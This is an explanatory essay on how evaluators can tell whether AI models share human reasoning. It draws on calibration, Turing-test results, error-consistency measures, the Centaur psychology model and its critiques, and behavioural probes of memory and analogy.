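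We can treat a score as a probability only if we know the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 91% of the pictures it scores as 91% negative really are by someone else. Checking this takes many pictures of known authorship that the system has not seen, and there are only about 25 Van Eycks, so few can be set aside for testing. According to a news story carried by KQ2, the company gave a disputed Van Gogh in Oslo a 97% chance of being genuine, and more conventional studies later supported that result. But one such case cannot show that the percentages are calibrated, and Rubens specialists reject the company's 91% result against *Samson and Delilah* in London.

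The reliability of a result also depends on what share of the submitted pictures is genuine. *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* (Kallir, 2026) describes an institute that receives more than 100 supposed works by Egon Schiele each year, about 95% of them fakes or misattributions. Suppose a test correctly classifies 90% of genuine works and 90% of the others. Out of 1,000 such submissions, it would accept 45 of the 50 genuine works and 95 of the 950 others, so only 45 of the 140 accepted works, or 32%, would be by Schiele. If half the submissions were genuine, 90% of the works accepted by the same test would be by Schiele.

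A score of "91% negative" does not mean that someone else painted 91% of the surface. The company scores parts of a picture separately when it wants to comment on them. In Rembrandt's *Polish Rider*, some sections scored between 69% and 83% in his favour. Results can also depend on the system. Two AI models gave different results for the same Raphael, according to the title of a 2023 opinion article listed in Art Recognition's *In the news*.

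### Judges who mistake a model for a person

The Turing test applies a kind of connoisseurship to conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had each judge chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was the person. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a young introvert who used slang, judges picked it as the human in 73% of trials.

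Judges who could not tell GPT-4.5 from a person would pick the machine about half the time. These judges picked the real person in only 27% of trials, so they must have noticed some difference and drawn the wrong conclusion from it. GPT-4.5 apparently fitted their idea of a person better than the actual people did, much as Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* fitted what scholars expected of Vermeer. The result is good evidence that the judges' cues were unreliable, but it is not evidence that the model's conversation was the same as a person's, let alone its reasoning.

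Without the instruction to play a character, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in only 36% of trials. The instruction may have changed some of the steps the model used to choose its replies, but the weights were the same in both conditions, so it did not give the model a way of reasoning that it hadn't learned in training. The instruction's few lines about slang and shyness doubled the rate at which judges took the model for human, which suggests that they were responding largely to its manner.

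An older experiment separates style from ability more directly. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned small open models on answers from ChatGPT. The imitators picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style, and human raters judged about 70% of their answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem solving, the imitators had hardly improved on the models they started from, except on tasks that the training examples covered well.

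Current models are far more capable than those in the experiment, so its results don't show what current models can do. But they do show how raters can be misled when they can't quickly check many of the answers and a fluent style makes the answers look right. Someone who reads a model's tidy argument and finds it human may be making a similar mistake.

### Counting shared mistakes

Errors are usually a better cue than style. If two pupils both write that 27 and 15 make 32, they probably both forgot to carry. There are many ways to go wrong, so shared errors narrow down the possible methods more than shared right answers do.

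Error consistency measures how far two systems fail on the same questions, after allowing for the overlap that we would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two systems agree on a question if both get it right or both get it wrong. If their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is the chance that both are right plus the chance that both are wrong. For a person and a model that each get 80% right, this is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Suppose that they actually agree on 84% of the questions. Then

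κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

A κ of 0 means that a person and a model agree no more than chance predicts, and a κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same questions. The table shows some ways they could each get 80 of 100 questions right.

| Case | Both right | Only the person right | Only the model right | Both wrong | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
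| Unrelated errors, but half the questions are easy | 68 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 0.25 |
| The example above | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0.5 |
| Errors on the same questions | 80 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The second row shows why a positive κ is not enough to show shared reasoning. Both get all 50 easy questions right and 60% of the 50 hard ones, and their errors on the hard questions are unrelated. Their κ is 0.25 because the same questions are hard for both. This can happen even if they use different methods, since long sums are harder than short ones for almost any method. To reduce this problem, evaluators can calculate κ separately for questions of similar difficulty and compare it with the κ between two people.

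The formula also ignores which wrong answer each system gave. If one pupil writes 32 and another writes 52, κ counts this as agreement, although they made different mistakes. It also becomes unreliable when errors are rare. If a person and a model each get 99 of 100 questions right, κ is 1 when they miss the same question and about −0.01 when they miss different ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann used this measure in *Beyond accuracy* (2020) to compare people with image-recognition networks. The networks made errors similar to one another's, but their consistency with people was little better than chance, which accuracy alone would not have shown.

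### Soup, stoves and the points of the compass

Language models can resemble people much more closely in their mistakes. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, wrote 433 short problems about everyday cause and effect and gave them to 142 people and 46 models. In one problem, the soup is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and the solver has to choose whether the soup gets warmer or colder. The intended answer is colder, because the soup isn't on the stove.

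People got 71% of the problems right on average. The model that followed their pattern most closely, Google's Gemma 4 12B, got 61%. Studdiford and Lupyan grouped the problems into 22 combinations of topic and question format, and the correlation between human accuracy and the model's preference for the right answer was 0.89 across these groups. In one problem, a city is north of Ali, and it is still north after Ali turns around. Both people and the model did worse when a painting replaced the city.

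Changing a single noun sometimes greatly changed how many people answered correctly. When coffee was on the table and Ali turned on the stove, 79% correctly answered that the coffee would get colder. When the coffee was replaced with stew, fewer than 1% answered correctly. Careless clicking doesn't explain such errors very well, because a second group of participants tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same problem again.

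Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that people and models both reason about everyday events largely by matching patterns, meaning they respond to the whole familiar situation and not just to its abstract causal structure. The shared errors are evidence against the idea that people reliably apply an abstract rule while models only match patterns. They are weaker evidence that people and models match patterns in the same way.

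One reason is that the high correlation is across groups of problems, so some of it may reflect only that the model and people both do worse on the same topics, as in the second row of the table. Problems that differed only in an irrelevant noun are a fairer test of whether the same details lead both to make errors. Among these, the correlation between Gemma's responses and people's accuracy was only moderate, at 0.40.

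Some of the errors may also come from how people read the problems. We do not usually mention that someone turned on a stove unless it matters to the story, so a reader of this odd text may reasonably assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, without misunderstanding how heat works. A model trained on human writing would learn the same convention, and could give the same answer without sharing much of the reasoning behind it.

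The human answers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk in January 2025, when participants could already consult chatbots. Studdiford and Lupyan looked for a separate group of participants whose answers were suspiciously close to the models' and found no sign of one. This makes widespread copying unlikely, but it doesn't rule out occasional chatbot use.

### The evidence from inside the models

The study's subtitle refers to "shared mechanisms", and Studdiford and Lupyan did examine the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. For each problem they wrote three variants that changed the causal structure, for example by replacing "north" with "south", and three that changed only an irrelevant detail, for example by replacing a painting with a mountain. They then replaced a head's activity on the original problem with its activity on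 a variant and measured how much the model's answer shifted.

This let them pick out heads that respond mostly to content and heads that respond mostly to structure. They then switched off increasing numbers of each. In Gemma, switching off content heads reduced the model's resemblance to people much more than switching off the same number of structure heads or randomly chosen heads. The pattern held across the 15 models they analyzed this way.

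The experiment shows that content heads help to produce the human-like responses. But switching them off also lowered Gemma's accuracy more than switching off random heads did. Content heads tend to be in earlier layers, so later parts of the network may depend on them. Some of the lost resemblance to human responses could therefore come from general damage, since a model that can no longer do the task properly will also stop making human-like mistakes.

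More importantly, all of this evidence comes from the models. Studdiford and Lupyan acknowledge that they could not directly examine people's mental representations. They infer the human mechanism from behaviour, so for people, the claim of a shared mechanism rests on the same matching answers it is supposed to explain. The internal evidence adds a more specific hypothesis about people, which psychologists could test.

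The most accurate models resembled people less. DeepSeek-R1 got 90% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 87%, partly by avoiding common human mistakes. Their accuracy doesn't show that they use an abstract causal model, since they may just match patterns better. But because they resemble people less, evaluators should not extend a finding about Gemma 4 12B to the strongest systems. As models improve, they will also make fewer errors for evaluators to compare with human errors.

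### Learning rules from human answers

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) shows how much training can add to this kind of resemblance. The study used data from an earlier experiment in which people worked out the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". Participants saw a few shapes of different colours and sizes, guessed which were wudsy, and learned the right answers before seeing the next set. The meaning was one of 112 rules, such as "blue", "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object".

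Several models learned about as well as people when they received the shapes as text. Gemma 7B, an older and smaller model than the one in the causal-reasoning study, labelled 84% of the objects correctly in the last quarter of each list, the same as the human average. Loo and colleagues then compared the responses object by object to see whether the model was unsure or wrong about the same objects as people.

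They fine-tuned one copy of Gemma on people's responses and another on the correct answers. For the first copy, if 70% of participants had called an object wudsy, training pushed the model towards giving that answer a probability of 0.7. On lists of objects that neither copy had seen, the first explained 84.8% of the variance in people's responses, so its probabilities closely followed the human percentages. The second explained only 57.6%, although it was right more often.

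Loo and colleagues read the first result as evidence that the tuned model performs computations similar to a human learner's. The model certainly did more than memorise, since it matched people just as well on 20 rules left out of its training, although these were built from the same logical parts as the training rules. But tuning made almost no difference on two rules about which shape had the majority or minority colour, an idea that the training rules never used.

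But the difference between 84.8% and 57.6% comes from training on human answers instead of correct ones. The lower figure may be the more interesting sign of a shared process, because nobody had trained that copy to reproduce people's responses in this task. Some of that match still comes from learning the rules, since people also gave many correct answers. The result is a little like showing a forger a page of Botticelli's ears. His next ear will be more convincing, even on a face he has not painted before, so connoisseurs should then rely on ears less.

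### Whether human errors can come from human text

Most models are not trained directly on the answers to a psychology experiment, but they may still learn human errors from examples and descriptions in ordinary text. Testing them on new questions does not rule this out.

Text can also teach a network an error that nobody wrote down. When a story mentions stew and a stove, the stew usually ends up hot. A network that learns this will tend to answer "warmer" when asked how the stew's temperature changes, even if the stew is on the table. A person may have picked up the same expectation from years of cooking. Their shared mistake would show that both had learned from a world in which stew goes on stoves, but not whether they used that knowledge in the same way.

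Studdiford and Lupyan tried to rule out simple versions of this explanation. They measured how common each three-word sequence in a problem was, and how improbable the text was according to GPT-2, an early language model. The larger models still predicted human accuracy after controlling for both, so the shared errors depend on more than familiar strings of words. But GPT-2 is a weak model that misses much of what a modern network learns from text.

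A more direct test would be to train two identical small models, one on a body of text and the other on the same text with examples and discussions of a particular error removed. If only the first model made the error, it probably learned it from the removed passages. If both did, the error might come from more general regularities in the text or from the way such networks learn. If a network that had never learned from human language made the same error, that would be stronger evidence that it processes information as humans do, because it could not have copied the error from us.

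## Changing the task to separate rival explanations

A person and a model can make the same mistake for different reasons. To find out whether they did, an evaluator can use a behavioural probe, which is a change to the task that affects one possible process but not its rival. Before running the test, the evaluator writes down what each process would do after the change.

Suppose a model answers 42 to 27 + 15, and the evaluator wants to know whether it adds in columns or recalls stored sums. The evaluator can pose the same sum in base 8, where the second column counts eights instead of tens. Seven plus five is twelve, which is one eight and four left over, so a model that adds in columns writes 4, carries 1 and gets 44. A model that recalls the stored sum still answers 42.

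An answer of 44 is evidence that the model didn't just recall an ordinary sum, but it doesn't show that the model added column by column. It could have converted both numbers to base 10 (23 and 13), added them to get 36 and converted that back to 44. Longer numbers might separate the two methods. Each extra digit adds one easy step to column addition, while conversion involves larger and larger powers of eight, so errors should increase faster if the model is converting. The training data may also have included many base-8 sums, so an evaluator might prefer a rule that few texts contain, such as carrying at eight in the units column and at nine in the next.

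The table shows four common kinds of probe, with examples from tests of Centaur, the model fine-tuned on transcripts of psychology experiments.

| Change | Example | Expected from the human process | Expected from a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| New wording, same structure | A game about spaceships becomes one about magic carpets | Little change | A process tied to the familiar words fails |
| New rule, same wording | The better of two slot machines becomes the worse one | Switches after some losses | A habit of repeating choices continues |
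| Instructions removed or contradicted | The description of the task disappears | Worse, if people need the instructions | A process that ignores instructions is unaffected |
| A limit that people have | The list of digits to remember gets longer | Recall fails after about seven | A system with a larger memory carries on |

### How Centaur was built and what it predicts

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) started from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights. They wrote out the records of 160 psychology experiments as text, creating a dataset called Psych-101 that contains 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. They kept Llama's own weights fixed and trained additional ones, equal to 0.15% of the original number. Only the participants' responses counted towards the loss, so training did not reward the model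 for predicting the instructions.

Centaur was trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. It was compared with the original Llama and with specialised cognitive models, each a set of equations that psychologists wrote for one kind of task. Centaur was also tested on experiments outside Psych-101. The table gives the average loss for each, where lower is better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
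|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Spaceship game retold with magic carpets | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Slot-machine game with a third machine | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, based on a law school admission test | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 for the participant's actual choice, a real improvement on Llama's 0.56 (a loss of 0.58). The comparison with specialised models is a little unfair to them, though. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such models to each participant separately, whereas here one set of parameters had to serve everyone.

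The magic-carpet test counts against a process that depends on the word "spaceship", but a model that had learned typical sequences of choices in games with this structure could also pass, because the structure is the same. Adding a third slot machine is a larger change, but Psych-101 already included games with more than three. The logical reasoning test is the furthest from the training data, since Binz and colleagues had excluded all such experiments. Fine-tuning improved predictions there too, although a loss of 1.65 means the model assigned a probability of only about 0.19 to the responses people gave.

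Predicting new participants' behaviour as well as Centaur does doesn't seem to require a very large model. In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained 14 smaller models on the same data, and one with 0.6 billion weights could match their reproduction of Centaur. On familiar experiments, all 14 beat the best model that had not been fine-tuned, but only three did so on 18 experiments from outside the training set. Larger models did better on these new experiments, so Centaur itself may do better than these results suggest.

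Binz and colleagues also used a study in which participants played four economic games and predicted another player's moves. The other player was either a person or an artificial player with matched statistics. In the participant's role, Centaur predicted the human players' moves with 64% accuracy and the artificial players' moves with 35%. The original participants had also found the artificial players harder to predict. The 64% figure comes from these games alone, although Live Science's *Can AI really simulate human thinking?* gives it as Centaur's top accuracy across a series of experiments.

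The gap, which Binz and colleagues regard as a sign of human-like behaviour, doesn't separate the explanations that matter most. Someone who imagines what another person wants should predict people's moves better than artificial players' moves, and so should a system that has only learned which moves people tend to make.

### Removing or contradicting the instructions

In one Psych-101 task, participants learn which kinds of tree grow best in two gardens. After the instructions, the transcript records each tree's leafiness and branchiness, the key the participant pressed to plant or reject it, and the points that followed.

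Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, altered the transcripts of this task and three others, choosing the four on which Centaur predicted people best. They tried three changes:

- They removed the instructions but kept the record of each trial.
- They removed everything except the keys that participants had pressed.
- They replaced the instructions with an order to output J at every choice, whatever the rest of the text contained.

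With the instructions removed or replaced, Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, and better than the original Llama on two of them. When only the key presses were left, it still beat the specialised models on two tasks. In every comparison, it predicted choices best with the original text.

Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't really understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues. Their results don't show that Centaur predicts people badly, but they are evidence about how it reaches its predictions, because they show how much of the fit remains when part of the text is missing. The three changes differ in how strong this evidence is.

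Even without the instructions, a careful reader could soon guess the task after seeing that a participant rejected a leafy tree, earned nothing and would have earned 50 points by planting it. A model that predicts well without instructions may therefore still understand the task.

The test that ordered the model to output J is harder to interpret. Liu and Ding reasoned that a model which followed the order would always choose J. But Binz and colleagues had trained Centaur to predict what a participant does next, and the transcript showed the participant pressing other keys too. A person asked to predict the next press might also conclude that this participant was ignoring the order. To find out, researchers would have to give people the same altered transcripts and ask them to predict the next press.

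The transcripts with only key presses provide the clearest test of the three, because nobody could work out from a string of letters which trees grow well. Centaur's success on two of these tasks shows that past choices alone can support good predictions. Its worse fit without the other text shows that it normally uses that text too.

Chris Burr of the Alan Turing Institute, who was not involved in either study, told Live Science that four tasks do not refute the wider programme but do "shift the burden of proof". That seems fair for the claim that Centaur models human thinking, though they hardly affect the claim that it predicts choices well.

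### How much past choices explain

People's choices form patterns over time. For example, someone who has pressed the same key five times may well press it again, whatever is on the screen. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from such patterns. They found that Centaur beat specialised models even when the text contained no task, but underperformed on other tasks once they removed the earlier choices.

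Binz and colleagues reported something similar for two experiments. When Centaur had to predict each response without seeing the previous ones, it did only about as well as the specialised models.

Using past choices is not a mistake in a model that is supposed to predict people, because people have habits. The more serious charge is that Centaur uses little else. Oh and Gobet tested this charge on eight of their smaller models, with transcripts from 27 experiments. They measured how much of each model's predictive success survived a change to the text:

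R = (ln k − loss after the change) / (ln k − original loss)

Here k is the number of options, and ln k is the loss from guessing evenly among them. With two options, guessing gives a loss of 0.693. If a model's loss rises from 0.45 to 0.49 without the instructions, R = 0.203/0.243, or about 0.84. An R of 1 means the loss stayed the same after the change, and an R of 0 means the model now does no better than guessing.

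| What remained in the transcript | Average R |
|---|---|
| Everything | 1.00 |
| Everything except the instructions | 0.84 |
| Choices and sentence layout, with details replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Choices only | −0.26 |

In the last two conditions, the transcript also kept a short statement of the available responses.

Removing the instructions reduced the models' performance only slightly, which agrees with Liu and Ding's finding. But the models did very badly without the details of what participants saw and what happened after each choice. This is strong evidence against the idea that models of this kind generally rely on past choices alone. It is compatible with Xie and Zhu's results, because Oh and Gobet confirmed that past choices were enough on the two sequential tasks Xie and Zhu had examined, and a shortcut that works on a few tasks need not explain average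 performance over 27.

A model that had lost all useful information, and whose probabilities reflected this, would score about 0, so the negative scores mean that the models gave high probabilities to wrong choices. Their training data contained no transcripts full of phrases like "some points", so unfamiliar text, rather than the missing details, may explain part of the fall. Researchers could test this by training a new model on the masked transcripts from the start. Oh and Gobet did not run these tests on Centaur, which is much larger than any of their models.

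Oh and Gobet also tested how the models' predictions changed when the earlier trials were shuffled, using 50 shuffles for each prediction. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects. The sets of objects were independent of each other, so shuffling should make no difference to the next prediction. In another experiment, people chose between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Each offer depended on their previous answer, so shuffling destroys the logic of the sequence. The fine-tuned models' predictions hardly changed in the first experiment but did in the second, as they should if the models had learned how each task works.

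This makes a crude shortcut less likely, but it doesn't favour a human process over another that also uses the details of the task. Oh and Gobet agree, and suggest using such models to estimate how predictable people's choices are, so that psychologists can see how much their own theories leave unexplained.

In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) gave five language models a description of the spaceship game but did not fine-tune them on people's choices. The models came close to Centaur's fit, and some of the differences were not statistically significant. However, the comparison used only 300 human decisions, so it could easily have missed a real difference. Da Pelo and colleagues argue from this result that Centaur's fit is no evidence of human-like mechanisms. But the five systems were language models too, so their success doesn't show that a very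 different kind of process can produce the same fit.

### Changing the rule without warning

Predicting a person's next choice is easier than behaving like that person for a whole experiment. For example, a game might have two slot machines, with machine 1 paying more often for the first 50 trials and machine 2 paying more often for the next 50. A participant picks machine 1 for 55 trials, notices the change and picks machine 2 for the remaining 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 trials after the first, but it never switches machines when it plays the game itself.

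Namazova and colleagues used a game like this to test Centaur. One machine paid out on 80% of trials and the other on 20%, and these rates swapped after trial 50. Centaur predicted the next choice better than Llama. The researchers then let each model play alone, adding its own choices and the resulting rewards to the transcript. On average, Centaur switched machines only weakly. In some of its 32 runs it kept choosing the same machine to the end, and in others it moved between the two almost at random. Llama, which lacks Centaur's fine-tuning, switched more clearly.

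Namazova and colleagues used a standard learning model, not people, to generate the choices that the models predicted. The learning model raises its estimate of a machine's value after a win and lowers it after a loss. But people do switch within several trials of such a reversal, so a run that never switches is a poor simulation of most participants.

The failure mainly concerns accuracy, because it shows that Centaur can predict people's choices well and still simulate people badly. It also gives some evidence about process, since a model that predicted choices by tracking each machine's payoffs should switch when the payoffs change, while one that relied heavily on the latest choices might not. A less damaging explanation is that a run starting with many identical choices looks like the record of a stubborn participant, so a good model might predict more of the same choice.

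The Wisconsin Card Sorting Test also changes a rule without notice. Participants sort cards by colour, shape or number, learn from feedback which rule is correct, and have to find the new one when it changes. People sometimes stick with the old rule or lose track of the right one. Centaur, which had no training on this test, made both errors far more often than people did, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. The higher error rates do not show what process produced Centaur's errors.

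The evidence on a third game conflicts. In the horizon task, players of two slot machines know whether they have one free choice left or six. People experiment more when they have six, because they can use what they learn. Binz and colleagues let Centaur play alone and found that its average reward was close to people's (54.1 against 52.8) and that it explored uncertain options to a similar extent. Namazova and colleagues found that having more choices left did not affect Centaur's choices the way it affects people's. The first group measured rewards and estimated how strongly Centaur favored exploration, while the second measured how often it chose the better machine. An evaluator relying on this task would need to run both analyses on the same simulations.

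### Limits that people have and models may not

Jeffrey Bowers, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, and his colleagues tested Centaur on tasks where people have well-known limits. In a short-term memory test, Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, while people can usually remember about seven. The researchers could also prompt it to respond within 1 millisecond in a reaction-time test, according to Kritik Bakış's *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (2025), which reproduces a news article from *Science*.

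The digit result bears on Centaur's accuracy because the model is supposed to predict what a person would do, and no ordinary participant would recall 256 digits. It also bears on process because it suggests a difference in functional architecture. A person has to hold the digits in a limited memory, while a transformer can draw on any earlier token within its context window, the amount of text it can process at once.

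Developers could probably remove the inaccuracy by training the model on thousands of transcripts in which people forget the eighth digit. The model would learn to produce human-looking lapses, but the digits would still be available in its context window, so here too a failure to match people is more informative than a success.

Centaur's reaction times, given in milliseconds, are much weaker evidence about process because the model produces them as part of its text output. Pylyshyn's warning about programs that print a response time applies to them.

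People tend to take longer to choose when they are less certain, so Binz and colleagues used the uncertainty in each model's predictions to predict nearly 4 million human response times. Statistical models based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variance in log response times, compared with 75% for Llama and 77% for the specialised models. These figures include differences between individuals that the statistical models estimated separately, so Centaur's uncertainty did not explain 87% by itself. Centaur's lead suggests that its uncertainty better reflects which choices people find difficult, but doesn't show that it is uncertain for the same reasons.

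### Prediction without a theory

The critique *Centaur: A model without a theory* makes three objections. The first is that Binz and colleagues did not subject Centaur to severe tests, meaning tests it would probably fail if the claims about it were false. A model can fit well on average and still fail on the particular effects psychologists use to choose between theories. This objection is about accuracy, and researchers can answer it by running the missing tests, as Namazova and colleagues began to do.

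Another objection in the critique is that Centaur lacks the most basic limits of human cognition, and so behaves implausibly after simple changes or absurd instructions. This objection directly concerns how the model produces its answers. The remaining objection is that even a model that passed every such test might explain nothing, because predicting behaviour is not the same as explaining it. Bowers compares Centaur to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one, since nobody would learn about gears by taking the digital clock apart.

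*Not Even Wrong* (2025) takes this objection further, arguing that the same method could model any behaviour, including behaviour that isn't human. Centaur predicts artificial players poorly, but this doesn't refute the argument, because researchers could fine-tune another copy of Llama on those players' moves. If that copy then predicted the moves well, few people would conclude that it had acquired the players' reasoning.

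Centaur can still be useful to psychologists. Binz and colleagues present it as a step towards a theory and a tool for finding one, and researchers can use a model to find predictable choices that existing theories miss, even if the model doesn't explain them. But the objection is correct for an evaluator who wants to know whether Centaur shares human reasoning.

Centaur's developers have mostly answered in general terms. Binz said that the model "needs to be externally validated by the research community" and that future versions would be better, as Whalen reports in *Groundbreaking New AI Trained on Psychology Studies Can Predict Human Behavior*. The team made Centaur freely available, which allowed critics to run these tests. Live Science asked the developers about Liu and Ding's findings but had not received a response by publication.

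Binz and colleagues' strongest answer is in their original results. Centaur predicted new participants, the magic-carpet game and the third slot machine better than a model that had only memorised its training examples should have, and Live Science notes that Liu and Ding did not address this. Binz and colleagues can now test predictions more broadly with Psych-201, which is 3.5 times the size of Psych-101. But more data of this kind will not settle the dispute about process unless the new experiments include task changes to which a human process and its rivals would produce different responses.

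### Analogies between words and symbols

Musker, Duchnowski and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning*, gave people and language models the same problems and the same altered versions of those problems. In one problem, a square goes with C C C, a rectangle with c c c and a circle with C C, and the solver must decide what goes with an oval. The natural answer is c c, because an oval is to a circle as a rectangle is to a square.

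A solver could also get c c without thinking about shapes at all, since the lower-case row follows the upper-case row. The researchers designed several versions to find out what solvers were using:

| Version | Change | What it helps to detect |
|---|---|---|
| Reordered | The rectangle comes first, then the circle, then the square | Reliance on the order of the rows |
| Distractor | An extra row pairs "pillow" with unrelated symbols | Difficulty ignoring irrelevant information |
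| Symbols only | The words disappear | Whether the pattern of symbols is enough |
| Unrelated words | "Banana", "fireplace" and "bean" replace the shapes | A tendency to use meanings even when they don't help |

The last two versions work best as a pair. The symbols follow the same pattern in each version, so a solver who ignores the words should do equally well on both. A solver who does worse with unrelated words has probably tried to find a connection between them.

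The best models matched people on several versions of these problems, but they were more sensitive than people to the order of the rows and had more trouble with the distractor. In a second set of problems, solvers had to discover which properties of a word mattered. For example, a horse might go with four asterisks and an ant with six exclamation marks, because the type of symbol shows whether the animal is a mammal and the number of symbols matches its number of legs. The best model did at least as well as people on all of these problems, and better on those that combined properties, which people found hardest.

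Musker and colleagues conclude that language models show one way analogical reasoning could work, but probably not the way it works in people. The differences in how people and models respond to reordering and distractors support this better than the overall scores. If people solve the problem by matching squares to rectangles and circles to ovals, moving a row should not affect them much. A model whose performance drops more after the move is probably also using the order. The models in the study are now at least two years old, and current ones may handle reordering and distractors much better. That would remove this evidence of a difference, but it would not show that the newer models match shapes as people do.

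### When a failed probe is misleading

A model can fail a probe for reasons unrelated to the process under investigation, such as a limit on how much text it can process. The transcripts in Psych-101 are long, with a median of 4,183 tokens and a maximum of 44,599. Two of the older model families that Oh and Gobet trained could process only part of the longer transcripts, and so lost 25% and 40% of the trials. If such a model misses a pattern that spans the whole experiment, it may not have received the trials that contain it. Oh and Gobet therefore based their main comparisons on models that could process nearly all of the text.

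Format can have a similar effect. A model might be able to add in base 8 but misread an unusual way of writing the base, or run out of space before giving its answer. An evaluator can check for this with control questions that make the same demands without the critical change. For the base-8 probe, these could include ordinary sums of the same length in the same layout, and counting from 1 to 20 in base 8. A model that fails the ordinary sums has a problem with long sums or with the layout, so its base-8 errors don't show that it was recalling stored answers.

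People also fail altered tasks, and evaluators sometimes forget to check how often. They may expect people to handle the change easily, and then treat any drop in the model's score as a sign of shallow processing. Testing people on the same altered questions, with the same instructions and examples, avoids this mistake. The hypothetical figures below show why this comparison matters.

| Solver | Ordinary sums correct | Base-8 sums correct |
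|---|---|---|
| People | 96% | 70% |
| Model A | 96% | 68% |
| Model B | 96% | 95% |

Model A's fall of 28 percentage points is close to people's 26, while Model B behaves differently. Without the human results, Model A would look like the one that had merely memorised its sums. Model B may still resemble some people, such as programmers who use base 8 at work.

Similar totals are limited evidence of shared reasoning, because people and Model A could be getting different sums wrong. If people usually go wrong by carrying at ten out of habit, they will answer 42 to 27 + 15 but get 21 + 15 right, where no column reaches eight. A model that recalls ordinary sums would give the same answers. The two could differ on 25 + 14, where the units add up to nine. Someone who carries only at ten writes 9, a digit that does not exist in base 8, and may notice the mistake. A model that recalls 39 as a whole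 has no such cue.

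## Measuring how behaviour unfolds step by step

Two solvers who give the same answer, even to an altered question, may have reached it in quite different ways. Psychologists therefore also record what people look at before they decide, how long they take and how each choice depends on the last. A process feature is a number that summarises some part of this behaviour, such as how often someone repeats a choice that was just rewarded.

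### What searches and repeated choices reveal

Suppose Dana is choosing between two flats and cares about rent, size and distance from work, in that order. A computer hides each of the six facts about the flats behind a box, and she clicks a box to open it. Psychologists developed this method, called Mouselab, to study choices between gambles. As *Automatic discovery and description of human planning strategies* explains, the clicks show which information a person considered.

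If one flat is cheaper, larger and closer to work, Dana will choose it whether she considers everything or only the rent. But if she has to click on a box to see each fact, her clicks will differ depending on how she decides. *A new task format for investigating information search and organization* compares the search patterns that different strategies predict. Someone using "take the best" opens the boxes for the two rents, sees that one is lower and stops. Someone who weighs up all the facts opens nearly every box and tends to go through one flat at a time.

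Clicks are evidence for a strategy only if it predicts them better than competing strategies do. According to *Testing process predictions of models of risky choice*, researchers studying gambles have rarely worked out numerical predictions about search from several theories and tested them against each other. They have mostly compared coarse differences, such as whether people search gamble by gamble.

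Psychologists can also learn from what people do after a win or a loss. In the Iowa Gambling Task, people repeatedly draw cards from four decks. *Validating the PVL-Delta model for the Iowa gambling task* describes the traditional version, in which they start with $2,000 in play money and usually make 100 draws. Decks A and B pay well on every draw, but their occasional losses are large enough that they lose money in the long run. Decks C and D pay less on each draw but make money in the long run.

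A person who has not worked out which decks are good may stay with a deck after a win and switch after a loss. Someone who knows that deck C is good and deck A is bad should stay with C even after a loss and leave A even after a win. *Effects of Anterior Capsulotomy on Decision Making*, a study of brain surgery for obsessive-compulsive disorder, found this second pattern in healthy participants by the fifth block of trials, but not in patients awaiting the operation.

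However, *Decomposing the roles of perseveration and expected value representation* (Worthy, Pang and Byrne, 2013) points out that people may stay with a deck out of habit or because they expect it to pay best, and that some earlier models used a single term for both. *Do Human Reinforcement Learning Models Account for Key Experimental Choice Patterns* compared six models on data from 1,428 people and favoured one of them, but no model has consistently done best across studies. So even if a language model stays and shifts as often as people do, an evaluator may not know what process produces the human pattern.

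### Different errors behind the same score

When people recall a list of words, they usually remember the first and last ones best. In *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (2025), a model that saw lists of 12 words later recognised all of them, whatever their position. The difference in tasks weakens this contrast, because position also matters less for people when they recognise words rather than recall them.

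In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten text-based memory tasks to 50 people and nine models. People could repeat 6.88 digits on average, while every model could repeat 20. The researchers then tried to make the models more forgetful by reminding some that people have limited memories and making others answer from a store with room for only four short notes. Both methods brought the models' digit scores closer to people's.

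People and models still made different errors. After getting one digit wrong, people got the next one wrong 71% of the time, compared with 56% for models reminded of human limits and 94% for models with the four-note store. The reminded models often reproduced the whole list with a digit or two changed in the middle, whereas models using the store tended to leave off the end. A score that counts only perfectly recalled lists would not show either pattern.

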